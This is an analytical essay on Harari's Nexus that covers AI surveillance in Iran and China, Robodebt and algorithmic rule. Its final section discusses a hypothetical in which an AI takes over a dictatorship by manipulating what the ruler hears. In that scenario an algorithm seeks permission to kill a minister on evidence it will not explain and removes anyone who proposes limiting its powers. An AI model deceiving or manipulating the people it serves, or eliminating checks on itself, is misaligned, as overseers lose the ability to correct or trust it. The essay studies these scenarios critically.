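# Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus on digital dictatorship and the Silicon Curtain

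## What does Nexus argue, and which danger does Harari put first?

*Nexus: A Brief History of Information Networks from the Stone Age to AI* (2024) is a book by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari about how societies handle information and what artificial intelligence may do to them. Harari holds a doctorate from Oxford, has lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is best known for *Sapiens* (2011), a history of the human species. The first part of *Nexus* covers stories, documents and governments, the second computers, and the third the politics of AI in democracies, in dictatorships and between states. The 2025 paperback adds an afterword of about twelve pages.

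### Information connects before it informs

Harari starts from the claim that power comes from cooperation among large numbers of people, never from one person's talent. Even a physicist who understands everything about the atom cannot build a bomb without miners to dig the uranium, engineers to build the reactor and farmers to feed everyone involved. Information holds large cooperating groups together, and Harari calls any such group an information network, whether it is a church, an army, a company or a state. His main argument in *Nexus* is that humans gain enormous power by building large networks, but the way they build them inclines them to use that power badly.

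Fiction binds people as well as truth does, and often better. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an autumn 2024 interview with the magazine Noema, Harari gives the portraits of Jesus as an example. Nobody recorded what Jesus looked like, so every portrait is an invention, yet the image and the story around it have united billions of people over nearly two thousand years. Truth still matters, since a state that gets its physics wrong will build a bomb that does not explode. But the state must also persuade millions of people to work on the project, and for that it needs ideology more than physics. Harari says the experts in ideology usually give the physicists their orders.

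He sets this account against what he calls the naive view of information, the belief that more information leads to truth, and truth to both wisdom and power. Harari's examples are Ronald Reagan's 1989 prediction that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control, and Google's mission statement. He grants that real successes support the belief. Around 1797, only about half of German children lived to fifteen. By 2020, 99.5 per cent did, which doctors could not have achieved without collecting and sharing huge amounts of medical data. But he argues that truth tends to lose an open contest with fiction. Truth takes years of work to establish, is often complicated and can hurt, while fiction is easy to produce and can be as simple and flattering as its author likes. Societies that want truth to win therefore have to fund institutions that look for it, such as universities, newspapers and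 courts.

Harari describes democracy and dictatorship as different kinds of information network, whereas most people think of them as differing in values. A dictatorship is a centralised network, in which information flows to one hub and decisions are made there. In a distributed network such as American democracy, much information still flows to Washington, but companies, associations and private citizens also exchange information and make decisions without asking Washington for permission.

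Democracies also have self-correcting mechanisms, institutions that can find and undo the network's mistakes, including those of the people in charge. Elections are the obvious example, but Harari thinks they achieve little alone, because a ruler who controls the courts and the press can hold a vote every four years and win it with 90 per cent. He cites Russia and Venezuela as countries where voters gave power to someone who then refused to give it up. He also thinks a society that loses all cohesion ends in anarchy, so he defends patriotism, in the sense of caring enough about strangers to pay for their schools and sewers.

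### The limit that held back the Soviet hub

Harari's political argument about AI depends on his explanation of why the Soviet Union lost the Cold War. He argues that the distributed American information network was more efficient than the centralized Soviet one. Moscow tried to gather the whole country's information in one place. Officials there could not process it fast enough, so they made bad decisions, above all about the economy, and nobody had the standing to correct them. In the United States, many separate bodies each handled a share of the information, and voters could replace politicians in Washington who got things wrong.

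AI might remove the bottleneck. Too much information overwhelms a human official, whereas a machine-learning system generally improves with more data. Harari (2018) made this argument in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for The Atlantic, six years before *Nexus*. A state that ignores privacy and puts everything about a billion people into one database will end up with better algorithms than a state with partial records on a million. A government that forces all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical files would gain a large lead in genetics. Concentrating information handicapped dictators in the twentieth century, but it could become their main advantage in the twenty-first.

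By 2024 he presented this as "one prominent hypothesis" and pointed out its weakness himself, which is that AI is fallible too. It would make the hub faster but no better at correcting itself. If a single system makes the decisions and no court, newspaper or election can challenge it, its errors will pile up as Soviet errors did. Harari calls this "Leninist AI" and expects it to end in disaster.

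The Soviet story has other weaknesses. It attributes the failure to limited capacity, but a hub can also fail because its subordinates send it false reports, and in a dictatorship they have every reason to hide bad news. Processing those reports faster would not correct them. A state that collects data directly from phones and cameras could, however, bypass its officials, which is one reason surveillance matters so much to the argument. The story is also in some tension with the prologue of *Nexus*, where Harari gives Stalin and his heirs a reasonable chance of winning the Cold War in the 1950s and 1960s, even though Soviet officials had almost no computers then either. If the contest was open for twenty years, the information limit worked slowly, and other causes must have helped to decide the outcome.

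### Agent or tool?

Harari's second claim is that AI is an agent rather than a tool. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for El País (Jiménez Barca, 2026), he defines a tool as something its user fully controls. It may be dangerous, but it makes no decisions. A knife, for example, cannot choose whether it is used to make a salad or to kill someone. An agent does make decisions, as an AI-guided drone might when it selects one building over another. An agent can also come up with new ideas. Harari's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016 with a style of play it had invented.

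*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), published by the Oxford Internet Institute, calls Harari's way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant. In *Nexus: Power is information*, a review for the magazine Barcelona Metròpolis, the computer engineer Josep Maria Ganyet (2025) objects that AI, however advanced it becomes, "remains a tool that depends on goals set by humans". Without a goal, he argues, the system is of little use. Ganyet accepts that people may misuse AI, but sees no reason why they should not manage this as they have managed nuclear weapons for nearly eight decades.

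Harari answers with the record of social media. The managers of Facebook and YouTube gave their recommendation algorithms the harmless-sounding goal of keeping users on the site for longer. The algorithms came to promote hatred, fear and greed, because these hold people's attention. Harari says nobody at either company had asked for that. *AI futures* (2026), a discussion of the book, picks out his gravest example, Myanmar, where the algorithms encouraged genocide. Many people raised the alarm at the time.

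Ganyet and Harari are partly addressing different questions. Ganyet asks where the goal comes from, while Harari asks who picks the means. In the social media case, humans set the goal, as Ganyet says they must, but no human selected the means that caused the harm. This is good evidence that people can set a goal without being in control, but much weaker evidence that AI wants anything. The companies could have changed the goal once people warned them, so humans still bear a good share of the responsibility, which the word "agent" tends to obscure.

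How much this matters depends on the danger in question. Harari's modest definition, a system that makes decisions, is enough to justify worrying about AI bureaucrats who refuse loans or pick bombing targets. The fear that AI will take power away from humanity as a whole requires a stronger assumption, that systems will keep pursuing an aim while people try to stop them. Over the years Harari has moved from dismissing this second fear to putting it first.

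### How the ranking changed

In 2018 Harari ranked tyranny first among the dangers. *Yuval Harari on Why Fascism is so Tempting* (Danaylov, 2018) reports that in a TED talk that spring he named information technology that makes dictatorships more efficient as the greatest danger to liberal democracy. In the Atlantic essay, published that October, he described AI as "a tool and a weapon". He found AI frightening because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel", and so would strengthen whoever was already strong. He thought people who worried about disobedient robots had the problem backwards. He did expect authority to pass to machines, but gently, as people learned to trust an algorithm's advice on careers or marriage over their own feelings.

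Five years later, Harari described AI differently but had not fully revised how he classified it. In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, a 2023 essay for The Economist, he described AI's new command of language as a threat to the survival of civilisation. That September he told a London audience that AI was unlike any earlier invention, including nuclear weapons. Fortune (2023) reports that he saw it as an "alien species" that could cause human extinction, yet he still called it a tool in the same talk.

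*Nexus* and the interviews around it dropped the word. The fear of 2018 remained: the prologue warns that a new totalitarian regime may succeed where Hitler and Stalin failed, and Harari now imagined surveillance empires with millions of AIs doing the work. But if AI is an agent, it may not obey, and then it threatens the dictator as well, who has let into the palace a subordinate he cannot control. Harari still had no time for the film version of the danger. The big robot rebellion was "nowhere in sight", he said, because the AIs of the day were idiots outside their speciality and AlphaGo could not bake a cookie. (This fits a Go program better than the general-purpose chatbots already on sale in 2024.)

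Harari feared that AI would take over from inside human institutions. He compared it to a corporate tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but has immense power within the American legal system because she knows how to use it. An AI in a bank or a ministry doesn't need an army to have power either. Once there are billions of AIs in hospitals, schools and armed forces, nobody can switch them off without shutting those institutions down too. He expected really formidable systems to arrive in 2040 or 2050.

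Harari then shortened his timetable. In a May 2025 lecture at Keio University in Tokyo, he ranked uncontrolled AI well above nuclear war and biotechnology as a danger, according to *AI 與人類信任危機* (飛虎行空, 2026), a Chinese-language blogger's summary. In that summary, he argues that everyone understands a nuclear war has no winners, whereas AI's real benefits make its risks hard to see. He adds that changes to the human genome take decades to show their effects, while a new AI model can follow the last one within days.

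Harari told The Economist in August 2026 that on the present course AI would have the upper hand within ten years. ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a Russian translation, gives his main example. Few people understand the bond market even now, and AIs could build financial instruments that no human understands. In the next crash, a president would then have to follow an AI's instructions without knowing why. Harari insisted that none of this is inevitable, and said it was irresponsible of Elon Musk and others who run AI companies to talk as though it were. According to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), the decisive question for him is whether people let AI's intellectual superiority turn into political and social control.

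Harari still sees human villains as a danger too. *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (Mladina, 2026), a Slovenian magazine interview from the same month, introduces him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia* (Abe, 2026) reports the complaint that big tech considers compassion, empathy and democracy irrelevant. These concerns are compatible with putting loss of control first, since the companies' race would bring it about.

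He stated the ranking most bluntly in London on 5 October 2026, in a public conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) takes its headline from his claim that fascism is not the worst case, because "Fascism is still human". He opposed the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), calling it unsafe and almost religious. He did not want all AI development to stop, and supported using existing systems in medicine and transport. Asked how much time was left to act, he said that nobody has any idea, which doesn't quite fit with the ten years he had given in August.

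Harari argued in London that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one, giving the example that chickens do not control humans. This is weak evidence, because humans design AI, train it and decide where to install it, while chickens did none of this with humans. And in Harari's own account of the bomb, brilliant physicists take orders from people who know no physics, because power in a network goes to those who hold the organisation together. He could reply that the gap between a physicist and a commissar is tiny compared with the one he expects between humans and AI, and that an AI that had mastered language would also be good at holding organisations together. The second reply seems better to me, though it rests on a forecast.

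### Alarm and remedies

In *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (2024), a review of *Nexus* for The Atlantic, the Northwestern University historian Daniel Immerwahr asks whether such an alarming warning helps anyone avoid the dangers. He likens Harari to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot, which raids libraries and boils history down to bullet points. A digest of reviews in The Week quotes Immerwahr's remark about a "taste for provocative simplifications" and his judgement that this is Harari's grimmest book yet.

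The Noema interview gives the criticism some support, because Harari's answers offer legislators little to act on. When asked what people could do in advance to slow the spread of AI through human institutions, he replied that they should understand the problem properly before rushing to solve the wrong one. He also said that anyone who hopes to manage AI with some built-in safety mechanisms and a few regulations has misunderstood what an agent is.

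Harari's more practical proposals include banning bots that pose as humans. He thinks democracy depends on conversation between people who trust one another, and he warns in GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari* that AI that simulates intimacy could destroy that trust. In the Tokyo lecture he argued that freedom of speech belongs to humans and not to algorithms. A platform should be responsible, much as a newspaper is, for the lies its own algorithm recommends to millions, but not for every lie its users tell, according to 飛虎行空.

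He also calls for new institutions that "combine the powers of humans and computers" to keep algorithms in check, as quoted in the Australian Book Review. Shortform reports that they would monitor AI and tell the public what it can do, because technology companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. Shortform rightly finds the plan abstract. Electe's *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, a software vendor's newsletter, warns that a watchdog with the power to decide what is true would itself concentrate power. Other reviewers came away more hopeful than Immerwahr. Duncan, in *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*, a review for The New York Times, values the book's reminder that democracies can still prevent the most dangerous excesses of AI. Cummins, in *Nexus*, finds that Harari "isn't a complete fatalist" but that readers must wait until the end for the hope.

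The answer to Immerwahr's question therefore depends on the danger. Rules on bots and platforms could protect public debate in a country that already has working courts and a free press. They would not help people living under a dictatorship, because the ruler would have to impose them on himself. On superintelligence, Harari mainly advises against racing to build it, and he has described the obstacle himself. 飛虎行空 reports that the heads of AI companies in the United States and China told him they would like to slow down but could not trust their rivals to do the same. When he asked whether they would trust the superintelligent AI they were building, they said yes.

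## Could AI give a government total surveillance and rule by algorithm?

In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari begins his argument about surveillance with the Securitate, the secret police of Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist regime in Romania. At its height, it had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers in a country of roughly 23 million people, but that was too few to track everyone all the time.

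Governments lacked enough people for two jobs. Someone had to follow a suspect or listen to a telephone line, and someone else had to read the report and decide whether it mattered, so every new informer made more work for the analysts. Harari argues that technology can now do both jobs. Phones, computers, cameras, microphones and drones collect the information without an agent present, and AI can analyze it all and punish dissent.

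Harari says little about punishment. Software can send a fine or block an account, but people still have to impound cars and guard prisoners, and the ruler has to judge how much punishment the public will tolerate. In Iran, his main present-day case, these tasks have been the difficult part.

### Iran's cameras and the headscarf law

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. Harari says the law used to be hard to enforce, and that the regime now enforces it with AI. Facial recognition cameras identify a woman driving her own car without a headscarf, and the state punishes her at once, for example by confiscating the car. According to a passage from *Nexus* in the Australian Book Review, the system texts a warning within seconds, which leaves no time for a human to review the decision.

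UN investigators documented much of this system in March 2025, at the end of a two-year fact-finding mission. According to an AP report carried by AccessWDUN (2025), officials were using drones to watch women in public places and had installed facial recognition software at the entrance gate of Tehran's Amirkabir University. AP says only that cameras on the main roads, Harari's own example, are believed to play a part. A member of the mission told UN News (2025) that the authorities also shut down Instagram accounts and confiscated SIM cards, particularly those of human rights defenders.

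The investigators also obtained Nazer, a police phone app that lets vetted members of the public report an uncovered woman in a vehicle, with the place, time and licence plate. *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent* adds that an update extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport, and that police kept confiscating cars. Nazer complicates the contrast with Romania, because a passenger who denounces a stranger on a bus does the work of a Securitate informer, using a phone app. A well-documented part of the Iranian system therefore still depends on people willing to inform.

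By the summer of 2026, this equipment was not keeping women covered. *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* (Najibullah and Kaviani, 2026) reported that the patrols that once enforced the law had largely disappeared and uncovered hair was common, though the law remained and the change was uneven. In AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026), one woman in Tehran described going bareheaded to a government office, where officials are normally strict.

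AP's explanation is political rather than technical. In 2022 Mahsa Amini died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf. Security forces killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed, and the authorities then relaxed the rules to keep the peace. In January 2026 a currency crash set off nationwide marches against the regime, and another crackdown killed thousands. War with the United States has made leaders even more cautious. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the supreme leader's father-in-law, said publicly in September that wartime conditions prevented leaders from acting on headscarves as they should.

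Enforcement has continued, however. Karimi and Lister (2026), in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, counted press reports of forced business closures in half a dozen cities, and a human rights group recorded at least seven cafés and restaurants shut in Tehran on one day in July. In August the authorities set up a Tehran court for "moral security", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court*, which also cites reports that the morality police were back on the streets. Closing cafés is an old method that needs no AI, and it makes owners enforce the rules themselves to avoid losing their businesses.

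Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) conclude in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the cameras were already failing to stop women's defiance before January. The cameras also did not keep millions of people from marching in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting people, and may have killed more than 30,000. This counts heavily against Harari's picture of automatic punishment, but it does not show that the cameras fail to identify women. If leaders know who is breaking the law but dare not punish so many people, their problem is political, and a government that felt safer could start using the same equipment again.

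### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They then searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts for purchases from the country's 7,837 facial recognition firms, and found 28,023 such purchases by police and other public security bodies.

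The two sets of records show that police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. This makes it hard to tell whether the purchases worked. If police buy most where they expect trouble, the places with the most AI may also have the most protests, which would make the technology look useless or counterproductive even if it helps.

To get around this problem, the economists used the weather, which can make protests more likely but isn't affected by police contracts. They compared how prefectures, the administrative districts below a province, responded to protest-friendly weather. Where the police had built up more facial recognition by the previous quarter, the same weather led to less unrest. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, so it is unlikely that the result merely reflects some prefectures being richer or more modern.

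Agencies that had bought more facial recognition went on to hire fewer police, and the jobs they did fill shifted towards skilled desk work. This bears directly on Harari's example of the Securitate, and is a modest version of the substitution he predicts. Two years after a first contract that followed unrest, a firm supplying the technology had produced about ten more software products, a rise of 48.6 per cent, and many were for commercial customers. Spending on repression thus funded innovation, which in turn improved the tools for repression.

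The study has limits. GDELT relies on press reports, and the Chinese state controls the country's press, although the economists argue that censors have generally left coverage of local unrest alone and that counts from Radio Free Asia are very similar. The same police forces were also buying high-resolution cameras, so part of the effect may come from the cameras and AI together. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability. The data stop before November 2022, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a system tuned to identify individuals worked poorly against a crowd united by a common grievance.

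The Chinese and Iranian results are compatible. Police who can identify the limited number of people at a local protest can deal with them one by one, but they would struggle to do the same with millions of women who go without headscarves. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), accepts that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Its gravest example is Xinjiang, where the Chinese state combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population. Total surveillance comes closest to reality there, against a minority that the state is willing to repress at great cost.

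### When people hide what they think

The main objection to Harari concerns the quality of the information. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) name him among the writers they are answering in *Spirals of Delusion*. They argue that an autocrat who has frightened critics into silence still has to find out whether his policies are working, and that machine learning looks like a way to learn what people think without letting them speak.

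But the software learns from records that fear has already distorted. Suppose a state trains a system on past arrests to find dissidents. The system will flag the groups the police already suspected, the police will arrest more of their members, and the new arrests will seem to confirm that the system was right. This also happens in democracies, but there the people affected have some chance of exposing it. Farrell and colleagues argue that in a dictatorship, the software has the same biases as the officials, and nobody is in a position to point this out.

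The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of the argument on Chinese censorship. He argues that the more a state represses people, the less they reveal, and the less useful information its AI has to learn from. He calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in the abstract of his paper, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces. Using an experiment and a dataset on censorship, Yang found that AI censors were less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people begin to say what they really think, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

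People evade the censors with puns, euphemisms and words that sound like the forbidden ones. Law (2026) explains in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that human reviewers therefore still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist with an interest in finding weak spots in the censorship, but he also gives an example of it working. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. When a man sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, the message vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

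A censor that lacks training examples could take them from countries where people speak freely. Yang found that such data helps, and according to the summary of his later essay on the Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page, autocracies even have the advantage in this exchange. Law is more doubtful, because political slang on Weibo differs from anything on Western platforms. Language models have become much better at recognizing allusions since Yang ran his experiment, so wordplay probably protects people less than it did, though the models still cannot learn an opinion from someone who never expresses it.

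Anastasopoulos and Lian add an argument from arithmetic. Imagine a system that is right 99 per cent of the time and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will probably catch all ten, or nine of them. It will also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, which is about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can chase them all and make enemies, or demand stronger evidence and let some opponents through. The two political scientists say that no amount of computing power can change this. That is too strong, since a system with one error in 100,000 would flag only about ten innocent people. To reach that accuracy, though, the state would need many reliable examples of secret dissidents, and these are what it lacks. (Iran's cameras have the opposite trouble, because the people they look for are not rare at all.)

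These objections weaken Harari's claim about efficient central control more than his claim about surveillance. Number plates and phone locations are harder to conceal than opinions, and Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects. To run an economy from one hub, however, a government has to know what people want, what they can produce and which policies are failing. Collecting data directly from citizens bypasses officials like those who lied to Moscow, but citizens have their own reasons to conceal things.

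A government that uses AI still relies on officials. Xi gave big data and AI part of the credit for his campaign against rural poverty, which set targets for local officials. Farrell and colleagues describe how some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures, and how the villagers later fell back into poverty. Harari says only that AI "might" make centralised networks superior, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim. Law says it remains unclear whether AI has much reduced the cost of internal security, and cites a Taiwanese institute that put China's spending on it in 2019 at 1,331.7 billion yuan, more than the official military budget.

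### Why a narrow skill can bring great power

Surveillance is only one way to govern people by software. Harari (2024) argues in *Beware the AI bureaucrats*, an essay for the Financial Times, that Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man faces a court whose workings he never understands, is a better guide to the future than *The Terminator*. He writes that people evolved to fear tigers but not "death by document".

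Harari explains the power of documents through the history of property. Before writing existed, a field belonged to a family if the neighbours agreed it did and kept their animals and harvesters off it. Nobody could sell it to a stranger if the neighbours objected, and no distant king could remember who owned what in hundreds of villages. About 5,000 years ago, officials in Mesopotamia began to record ownership on clay tablets. A person with the right tablet could then win the field in court even if all the neighbours disagreed. Owners could sell land more freely, and kings could tax it to pay for armies. Power moved to the people who wrote, stored and interpreted the tablets.

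In such a system, skill with documents is enough to gain great power, as Harari's example of a tax lawyer shows. A program can refuse a loan, reject a university applicant or send someone to prison, because other people and machines act on what it writes. News editing can also be a powerful job. Lenin and Mussolini both edited newspapers before they ruled countries, and algorithms now select what billions of people read first.

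Harari returned to the subject in his May 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford. In the official description on Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, AIs are "native bureaucrats" that can remember every law, transaction and scripture far better than a person can. According to the summary on the same page, he also answered critics who think AI can be powerful only in artificial settings such as chess. He argued that human intelligence depends just as much on an environment that took thousands of years to build.

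He concedes in the essay that AI bureaucrats are not necessarily bad. They may make the systems "far more efficient and even more fair", and could improve healthcare, education and justice. This concedes more than it seems to, because a human clerk may be tired, biased or open to bribes, and applicants who are unfairly turned away often can't prove it. His argument also leaves out where a bureaucrat's authority comes from. The clay tablet settled who owned the field only because a court agreed to enforce it, and a program has power over a loan only while the bank accepts its decision. An AI bureaucrat's power therefore depends on whether anyone can check and overturn its decisions.

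### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, shows what happens when a government stops checking the results of an automated system. The scheme used a simple rule that divided a person's annual income by the number of fortnights in the year, though the Australian Book Review describes it as AI.

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend the other 13 on benefits, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging spreads the year's A$26,000 evenly across all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and hidden A$13,000 in total. The government then demands repayment of any benefits that this nonexistent income would have ruled out, although the person owes nothing.

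The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites government data showing that fewer than 3 per cent of people on youth payments, and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year. Averaging was also unlawful because, as LSJ, an Australian lawyers' magazine, explains, the welfare agency had to be satisfied that a person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure cannot show. Officials had previously used averaging only rarely, usually with the person's agreement and alongside other evidence. The government now planned to apply it to more than 850,000 cases, far more than a single clerk who misunderstood the rule could have affected.

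The government was slow to correct the scheme. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public was criticising it heavily by the end of 2016. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that". The government kept going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The law firm Gordon Legal then took it to court on behalf of the people affected. In 2020 the government settled the case and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, and the prime minister apologised.

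The royal commission, a public inquiry that could summon witnesses, heard 115 of them and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) summarises the commission's final report of July 2023, which found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the Social Security Act. Community Legal Centres Australia complained in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters remained opaque and that software still made some decisions to suspend people's payments.

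Robodebt supports Harari's view that automated administration can cause harm, and shows that this can happen even when the system is not intelligent. Because its method was simple, victims who knew about the averaging could prove the mistake with a payslip, whereas a person refused benefits by a machine-learning system may have no calculation to check. But a capable AI with access to the payslips might never have made such a crude error, which supports Harari's concession.

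A state without independent courts and a free press would have lacked most of what ended the scheme. The victims would have had no independent judge to go to, and critics like Whiteford would have had good reason to keep quiet. China's Health Code, the phone app that controlled movement during the pandemic, gives an idea of the result. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people whose codes turned red and who went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. Beijing did lift most of its Covid controls that December, after protests in which people held up blank sheets of paper, so a dictatorship can reverse a failed policy. But the authorities then detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of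 what had happened.

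## Could an AI end up controlling a dictator?

The Henan officials who turned health codes red were using the state's software for purposes of their own. Rulers have always had reason to worry about what subordinates do with delegated power, and in chapter 10 of *Nexus* Harari argues that AI could become the most dangerous subordinate of all. His argument has four premises:

1. Autocrats lose power to their own subordinates more often than to popular revolts.
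2. Whoever controls what a ruler hears can control the ruler.
3. An AI that ran a dictator's surveillance and advised him on the results would control much of what he hears.
4. In a centralised state everyone takes orders from one person, and no other body can overrule him.

An AI could take over a dictatorship by manipulating the dictator alone, which Harari calls an algorithmic takeover. The dictator might keep his title while the AI made the decisions.

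Harari supports the first premise mainly with Roman history. In the Noema interview, he points out that no Roman emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, while generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Rome is a poor test, because its subjects had hardly any means of staging such a revolution. The modern record is better evidence. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them and popular uprisings only 32.

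The two causes can also work together. Ceaușescu fell in December 1989 because crowds rose against him and then the army changed sides. Soldiers who refuse to shoot are also disobedient subordinates, and a ruler who replaced them with machines might be safer.

### Tiberius and Sejanus

Harari's main story is about the emperor Tiberius, who left Rome for the island of Capri in 26 CE. Tiberius relied on Sejanus, who commanded his bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard, and controlled the emperor's communications with the outside world. If Tiberius had moved against him openly, Sejanus could have kept him on Capri and told the Senate and the army that he was too ill to travel.

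Tiberius escaped by secretly winning over Macro, who commanded Rome's fire brigade and night watch. Macro organised the overthrow of Sejanus in 31 CE and received command of the guard as his reward. Harari writes that Macro had Tiberius killed a few years later. Tacitus agrees, but Suetonius records several accounts of the death, including one from natural causes. The reading notes *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* quote his lesson: "Power lies at the nexus where the information channels merge."

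The story supports the second premise, that control over what a ruler hears can become control over the ruler. It also shows how the ruler can escape that control. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia warned him about Sejanus in a letter. That one message, sent through another channel, was enough to start Sejanus's fall. An AI would therefore have to control every channel, or at least discredit the ones it didn't control. Sejanus became so busy running the empire that he lost touch with daily security. An AI might do better because it could read every message at once.

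Libertarian Guide's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review reposted from Reason magazine, complains that Harari bends Roman history to fit his thesis about information. Its example is the fall of the Republic, but the complaint partly applies here too. Sejanus had several thousand armed men, and without them, controlling the emperor's letters would have given him much less power. An AI that only supplied information would likewise be in a weaker position than one that could also command drones or order arrests.

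### The call at four in the morning

In an imagined conversation, *Nexus* shows how an AI might use such a position. A surveillance algorithm wakes the Great Leader at four in the morning and tells him that it has found a pattern in trillions of data points. The defence minister plans to assassinate him within hours, it says, and the killers are ready. The algorithm asks for permission to kill the minister first. The leader objects that the minister is his most loyal supporter, and asks whether deepfakes might have fooled it. The algorithm replies that it has checked, but that explaining how would take a couple of weeks.

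If the warning is true and the leader ignores it, he dies. If he trusts it, he kills a powerful man on evidence he cannot examine, and the algorithm can remove anyone else in the same way. It would presumably start with any minister who proposed limiting its powers. The leader would still give every order, but only against the people the algorithm had chosen. Harari thinks a system could manipulate people simply because doing so helped it reach some other goal, so the algorithm need not be conscious or greedy for power.

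A real leader would have more options than the one in the story. With an hour to act, he could leave the building, put the minister under guard and send a rival security service to look for the killers. Dictators have often kept several such services so that they don't rely on just one for bad news. In the Noema interview, Harari says that manipulating "a paranoid Putin or a paranoid Maduro" would be like taking sweets from a baby. Paranoia does make a ruler easy to frighten, but it also makes him slow to trust any one adviser, including an AI.

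Harari does consider supervision by a human institution, but one strong enough to overrule the AI might also limit the dictator. That is a real drawback, though dictators already live with it. A second AI, built by different people from different data, might limit the dictator less, provided that the two AIs did not share the same faults and the dictator had some way to settle their disagreements.

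In 1937 Stalin believed a false alarm from his secret police, who accused Marshal Tukhachevsky and other commanders of conspiracy, tortured them into confessing and shot them on his orders. Stalin kept control of the police, and later had two of their former chiefs, Yagoda and Yezhov, shot as well. Every successor knew this. A human informer who misleads a dictator risks being killed.

### Why prison does not frighten a chatbot

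An AI could also cause problems for a dictator without seeking influence. Regimes control people partly through fear, and Harari argues that bots are immune to fear and punishment. His example in *Nexus* is the Russian constitution, which guarantees freedom of thought and speech. Russians know not to rely on that promise, but a chatbot trained to uphold Russian law and values might take it literally, compare it with what happens to critics, and start denouncing the government.

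Researchers who tested Russian chatbots found something closer to the opposite. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measured how often models refused questions about political figures. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian. Some of these refusals may be innocent, since the researchers noticed that their count could include answers in which a model said it did not know the person.

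China provides much more evidence. Its 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people against the state or the socialist system. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could shape opinion. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

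In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media, and asked each one in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also sometimes gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

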